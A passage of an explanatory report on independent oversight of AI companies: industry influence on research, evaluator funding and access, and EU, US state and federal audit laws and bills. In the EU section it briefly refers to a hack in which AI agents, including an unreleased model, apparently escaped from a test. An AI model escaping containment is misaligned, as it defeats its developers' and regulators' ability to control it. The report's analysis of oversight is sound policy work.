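Real trials show a similar pattern. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* looked at trials comparing statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, with other drugs. The results tended to favour the sponsor's product, even among trials that industry had paid for. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. None of these comparisons can show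 that a competitor's drug is better.

A sponsor can also direct attention to a different cause of the problem. The same article cites a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry, which found that 40% concerned physical inactivity and only 10% concerned highly processed food. Lack of exercise is bad for people, so all those projects could have been sound.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes the same risk in a partnership between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research. Four outside labs were to get data on teenagers' use of a Meta platform but couldn't ask which posts the teenagers had seen. Meta's own research had found that material close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.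 A lab might accurately report that time on the platform has little effect on wellbeing, without being able to test whether particular posts do harm. The restriction may be justified to protect teenagers' privacy, but it prevents the labs from studying one of the most worrying questions.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose methods already tend to produce results it likes, without changing their findings or pressuring them. This could happen in a programme like OpenAI's wellbeing grants, where the company's own researchers help choose the winners, even if OpenAI never comments on a draft.

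The standard of proof matters too. In one early study of wellbeing, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as statistically significant if a result at least that strong would arise by chance less than 10% of the time. The later Facebook deactivation experiment used a stricter test. It found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. A result at least that strong would arise by chance 1.5% of the time, but adjusting for the many outcomes tested raised the figure to 7.6%, and the researchers treated the fall as not significant. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and academics had the final say over that paper, so this isn't evidence that Meta rigged it. But readers who compare the two studies would be holding evidence of harm to a higher standard than evidence of benefit.

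### Academics' ties to technology companies

Academics who study technology companies often have ties to them, and many don't disclose those ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers looked for authors who had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for one of them, or published with their employees. They counted only ties within each journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

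About 49% of the papers had at least one tie of this kind, but only 20% had one that a reader could identify from the paper itself. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and 30% of the reviewers whose names were public had ties. The published papers disclosed none of the editors' or reviewers' ties. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), Joseph Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit all the social media research they have published and correct the record where authors broke the rules.

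The study also estimates that only one paper in five had no ties among its authors, editors or reviewers. This figure is less certain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 who agreed to be named.

The team counted some ties broadly. A researcher who recently wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as having a tie even when the new paper is about Facebook. But public records missed much of the funding. When the team checked them against editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Outsiders can't easily check the classifications, because the team withheld its data to avoid identifying individuals.

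Ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and less common in research on how platforms work. Companies may be drawing academics towards user behaviour and away from product design, or they may just be supporting people who already wanted to study users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell which, and they didn't test whether papers with ties reached different findings from other papers on the same question.

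A tie is a reason to ask questions about a paper, but it isn't proof of bias. The study discloses a few ties of its own, including Microsoft funding for a research centre to which two of its authors belong. Few readers would conclude that it was written to please Microsoft, and other people's ties deserve the same caution. To show bias, researchers need something to compare a finding with, such as the repeat checks in Gujarat.

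In AI research, the number of industry ties depends heavily on how they are defined. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted only papers that acknowledged company funding, about 10% of those at ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2022. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for or taken money from a big technology company. The first method misses unacknowledged gifts, and the second could include a job that ended 20 years earlier.

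Undisclosed ties also turn up in writing about policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company affiliations that it didn't disclose. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and the founders of several AI companies. Anyone could probably have looked these jobs up, but lawmakers shouldn't have to check whether people giving advice on regulation have ties to the companies being regulated.

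Money doesn't explain every gap in what academics study. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues searched 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in products already in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. The keyword search covered titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some relevant work. But if company money were the main cause, the difference between companies and universities would probably be larger. Strauss and colleagues point to another cause, that companies keep the records of how people use their products.

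### Why access matters more than money in AI

Gujarat's auditors could get into the factories because the law required the audit, and a plant that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity. An AI company, by contrast, can usually turn an evaluator away. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. METR already takes no company money, but it still had to let companies leave its 2026 pilot without public notice. Paying evaluators from a neutral fund would remove the financial pressure on them, but not the stronger pressure to keep their access.

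Funding is also relatively easy to find. At the upper estimate of $600,000 for a basic audit, auditing five companies four times each would cost $12 million a year. That is less than 0.03% of the $43.8 billion that Meta alone reported spending on research and development in 2024.

The repeat checks would be harder to copy for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but it can repeat a test on an AI model only if the company keeps that version available and gives the team the same access. Even then, a repeat test can't check some conclusions. It could show whether a model really solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, but not whether METR was right to call the risk of catastrophe "very low".

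Accuracy bonuses could therefore work for routine measurements but might do harm elsewhere. An evaluator paid more for agreeing with a second team would have less reason to try tests that the second team wouldn't think of, and those may be the ones that find a new danger.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified people. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified to do similar work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist AI evaluators employed only a few hundred full-time staff in total. These organisations aren't interchangeable, since a team that tests for biological dangers can't simply take over a test for deception. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields like this, though that would give evaluators more time to grow close to the company.

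### Pooled funds, assigned evaluators and other payment models

In an AI version of the Gujarat system, companies might pay a fixed levy into a fund. An independent body would choose a suitable evaluator from an approved list, pay a set fee, and have another team repeat some of the tests. A company could object to a conflict of interest, such as an evaluator partly owned by a competitor, but couldn't pick the replacement. The body would have to set the levy for several years at a time, so companies couldn't cut their payments after a harsh report.

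Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body that decides which firms may audit public companies and can investigate and fine those firms. Three former heads of the country's financial regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea, and companies still hire their own auditors.

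Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. They also want evaluators to disclose financial ties. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, and staff would have to wait before moving between a company and an evaluator. These rules would make it riskier for evaluators to do a poor job, but a company that chose and paid its evaluator could still reward a friendly one with more work. Brundage and colleagues accept that this problem needs other payment models and call for urgent work on them.

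Another option is for the people who rely on a report to pay for it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. Insurers, investors or large customers could pay for AI evaluations. They would want to know about dangers that might cost them money, but would have less reason to pay for research on harms that never lead to a claim. They might also keep the results to themselves.

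The company doesn't pay the checker when the money comes from public funding, as at the British institute, or from donations, as at METR. But governments can also apply pressure, as with the order that stopped CAISI from publishing its reviews. Public money for research is also limited. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that US federal grants for research on misinformation totaled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, a tiny fraction of what Meta spends on research and development in one year.

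Their most useful proposal for AI is that researchers study sensitive company data in secure "clean rooms", with independent boards, not the companies, deciding who gets in. A similar board could assign evaluators to unreleased models while the models stayed on the company's servers. This would apply the lesson of random assignment to access, which AI evaluators find hardest to get. But Gujarat's plants had to let their assigned auditors in, whereas an AI lab could refuse evaluators unless the board had the power to require access.

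## Laws that would replace permission with a duty to give access

Gujarat's factories had to let auditors in. As of December 2026, a few governments have given AI companies a similar duty, though mostly a weaker one. The European Union can examine the most powerful models without the developer's consent, and Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits from 2028. California and New York require companies to publish their safety plans but not to let anyone in to check. A bill in the US House of Representatives would go much further, but Congress hasn't passed it.

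### The EU: a voluntary code and compulsory powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

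Signatories of the Code promise to have independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The Code allows two exceptions. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is at least about as safe as one it has already fully assessed. It can also skip them if it started looking for a qualified evaluator early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still couldn't find one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

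The second exception is reasonable while there are so few specialist evaluators. But the company searches for and picks the evaluator, so it could reject a difficult one as unqualified.

Evaluators are entitled to "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, this can mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes", and the Code doesn't explain when each applies. They suggest that their three access levels match these standards. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access would suit a big jump in ability, and white-box access a step-change or a release that depends on the test results. The Commission doesn't have to accept this reading.

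The company sends its evaluators' reports to the Commission's AI Office, subject to confidentiality agreements, and publishes at most a summary. After a bad result, the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has promised to cancel the release if the risk isn't acceptable.

The Commission can act without relying on these promises. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. It can demand documents and access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Because the company chooses neither the examiner nor the questions, this is the closest of the arrangements so far to the public investigator that Arnold and Llerena wanted after the Hugging Face hack.

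That hack may become an early test of these powers. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover this kind of testing, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The argument is fairly strong for the unreleased model behind most of the attack, but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe. The exclusion also doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions. The drafters presumably had planned trials in mind, not agents that escape from a test, so a court could decide either way. If the lawyers are right, Europe's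 regulator can examine a company's public chatbot but not the stronger model it is still developing.

### California and New York: publication without inspection

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026, both require large developers to write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework", a documented plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to DLA Piper (2026). These developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a report with each major new model.

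Neither law gives an outsider the right to examine anything. Under SB 53, a company has to disclose how much it used outside evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by saying so. The state can fine a company for breaking the law, but it would usually have to learn of the breach from the company's own documents, an employee or an accident.

### Illinois: a yearly audit of the company's own promises

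In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits. Its law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later. It also sets rules on auditors' access and publishing the results. A company that breaks the law risks a fine, which the state's attorney general can seek, of as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

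*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer hires the auditor. The auditor checks whether the company is complying, which can catch a company that skips tests it promised to run. This is less useful if the promises were weak, because the company writes the framework. In the case of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, a compliance auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic carried out the assessment it had promised, whereas METR asked whether the survey supported Anthropic's conclusion and decided that it didn't.

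### California's SB 813: licensed verifiers that nobody has to hire

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses to check AI companies. California's SB 813 originally tried to give companies a reason to seek such checks. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version let a developer whose model was certified by one of these bodies use the certificate as a defence if somebody sued over harm the model had caused. Legislators first weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut, and then dropped the presumption.

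Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. A state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing verifiers. A verifier can charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must report each year on its methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but not on what it found at any particular company. A court can consider an audit as evidence but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive.

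No company has to hire a verifier or give one access. The office of the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, called the framework "voluntary" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Removing the liability shield probably improved the bill, since a company could have paid for a certificate and then used it against the people its product had hurt. But without a reward or a requirement, the companies most likely to volunteer are those that expect a good result. The agency must at least state publicly that it isn't endorsing any AI system, which should make the scheme harder to use as reputational cover.

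Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. It creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing the internal controls companies need to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a software trade association opposed both laws, fearing a separate set of rules for California while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

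### The Obernolte and Trahan bill

The most detailed federal proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They circulated a draft in June 2026 and introduced a revised bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has different duties for two sizes of developer:

- A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years. It would hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois.
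- A "very large" developer has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over three years. It would also have to keep a licensed verifier at work continuously.

The verifier would have a harder job than the auditor because it would judge whether the framework and the company's safety practices were good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that, in one of several specified ways, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

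Suppose Halden, the invented company that hid a powerful internal model behind a well-tested chatbot, were very large. The bill covers internal models, so Halden couldn't limit the work to its chatbot. It would have to provide the unredacted records, staff and systems that the verifier reasonably needed, and the verifier would have to report any important limit on its access. If the verifier found a serious weakness, events might go like this:

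1. On 1 March, the verifier sends its report to Halden and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. By 15 March, Halden tells the verifier what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended fixes.
3. By 22 March, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. By 31 March, Halden publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the department a response that includes the verifier's opinion.

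Halden would have no right to approve the report before officials received it. Halden could redact the public copy to protect trade secrets or security, but the department could read the full version and review any redaction it thought too broad. When Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence in November 2026, no official had a similar right to see what was missing.

Under the bill, Halden could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for denying access or failing to respond, but it wouldn't be directly required to follow the verifier's recommendations. Officials would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

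If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, even for internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost the company $10 million per violation per day.

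The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It targets laws such as SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act. Companies would have one set of rules instead of several, but if a future administration enforced them weakly, the states could do little to make up for it.

### Other federal bills, and where they stood in December 2026

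The House bill for accredited auditors that Reuters described in July appears to be the FRONTIER Act, because both have bipartisan sponsors and would create a Commerce Department post to oversee AI security.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the government itself run a testing programme, in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A company that released a system without cooperating would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The fine applies only to refusing to take part, so a bad test result wouldn't by itself block a release.

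Two other proposals address narrower problems. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend. Senator Mark Warner wants companies to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, which would make the current voluntary tests mandatory.

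None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

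| Law or bill | Who chooses the examiner | What the company must show | What becomes public | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company, which also pays | "Appropriate" access to the model | At most a summary | The company decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Documents, the model and its source code | What the Commission releases, minus trade secrets | Fines or limits on sale |
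| SB 53 and RAISE | Nobody | Its published plans, and incident reports to the state | The company's own documents | Fines if it broke the law |
| Illinois act | The company | What the act's access rules require | Audit results, under the act's rules | Fines if it broke the law |
| SB 813 | The company, if it wants one | Whatever it agrees to | The verifier's methods and funding | Nothing automatic |
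| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | The company, from a licensed list | Unredacted records, staff and systems | A redacted report within 30 days | A compulsory reply, and suspension if danger is imminent |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill (not passed) | The Energy Department | Code, data and weights on request | Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight | No automatic ban |

### Would the verifiers go easy on their clients?

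The FRONTIER Act lets the company pick its verifier, which was also the weakness of Gujarat's old audits. Few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, so a verifier that lost one as a client might struggle to replace it.

The bill includes some protection against this. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved badly protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. The Commerce Department could order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as the engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether verifiers were really independent.

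These measures would help, but in Gujarat repeat checks were routine, and auditors were assigned at random and paid fixed fees. Under the bill, repeat checks would happen only when officials asked for them. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some immunity, few firms might take the job, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But under the bill's immunity, the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

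Congress could strengthen the bill by having officials assign verifiers to companies. An independent board would be a better choice, because the officials would work for the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI and whose testing centre had to stop publishing its reviews.

### Are the tests good enough to license anyone?

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers, accepts that the necessary tests "don't exist yet". In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she argues this is a reason to license verifiers now. The best independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and guaranteed demand would attract the money and people to develop better tests. She was writing about the June draft, but her argument applies equally to the July bill.

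Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the bill doesn't fix technical standards in law, so verifiers could change their methods as models change. The bill would also let officials revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete.

Hadfield is probably right that access has to come before good tests, since METR learned a lot from working inside companies even though its methods were imperfect. But a licence may make a verifier's verdict look more certain than it is. METR couldn't get a robust measurement of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and weighing a model's benefits against its risk of catastrophe is far harder. A verifier might be able to say that a company's monitoring has a serious gap, but not that the overall risk is acceptable. The bill would require verifiers to make that broader judgement as well as describe their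 methods and limitations, and a company could quote the judgement without the limitations.

### Could audits leak secrets?

Industry critics of the June draft warned that audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill lets a company make its yearly auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits would make theft harder, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to back up a disputed finding. The rule for licensed verifiers is better because it allows only reasonable restrictions that are "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets. The department could apply the same rule to yearly audits without making a company's secrets much less safe.

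### Protection for researchers who have no agreement

The laws and bills above mostly deal with examiners that a company or government has chosen. Anyone with an account can also test a public model, but the company can close the account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research, so researchers risked bans or legal action. Companies had suspended some researchers for reporting flaws. None of the seven major developers in the study offered researchers comprehensive protection.

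The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that protects people who test a product in good faith. Researchers who look for security holes in ordinary software already have similar protection through company promises, accepted rules for reporting flaws and safeguards from the US Justice Department. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for the same protection.

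Researchers protected by a safe harbour also need somewhere to send their findings. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, which defends free speech, summarises a paper by 34 experts who found that many researchers never report the flaws they discover. Others tell only one developer, even if the same flaw affects several companies' models. The experts want a shared reporting system as well as legal protection.

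The FRONTIER Act would provide part of this. Members of the public could report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department confidentially, but officials would be required to read only the companies' reports. The bill's official summary mentions no protection for researchers. The EU Code does better, since signatories promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules, such as leaving users' private data alone. But the promise covers evaluators the company has given access, so it does little for those the company has turned away.

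One worry is that criminals would claim to be researchers. A safe harbour can deal with this by protecting only people who avoid harming users and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing. Prosecutors could still charge people for actual attacks.

Even a strong safe harbour wouldn't let researchers see an unreleased model or switch off its safeguards, so it can't replace a right of access. It would protect people whose work doesn't depend on the company's cooperation. For example, if OpenAI had ended its relationship with METR after a critical report, a safe harbour would have let METR keep testing OpenAI's public models without worrying that the company would close its accounts.
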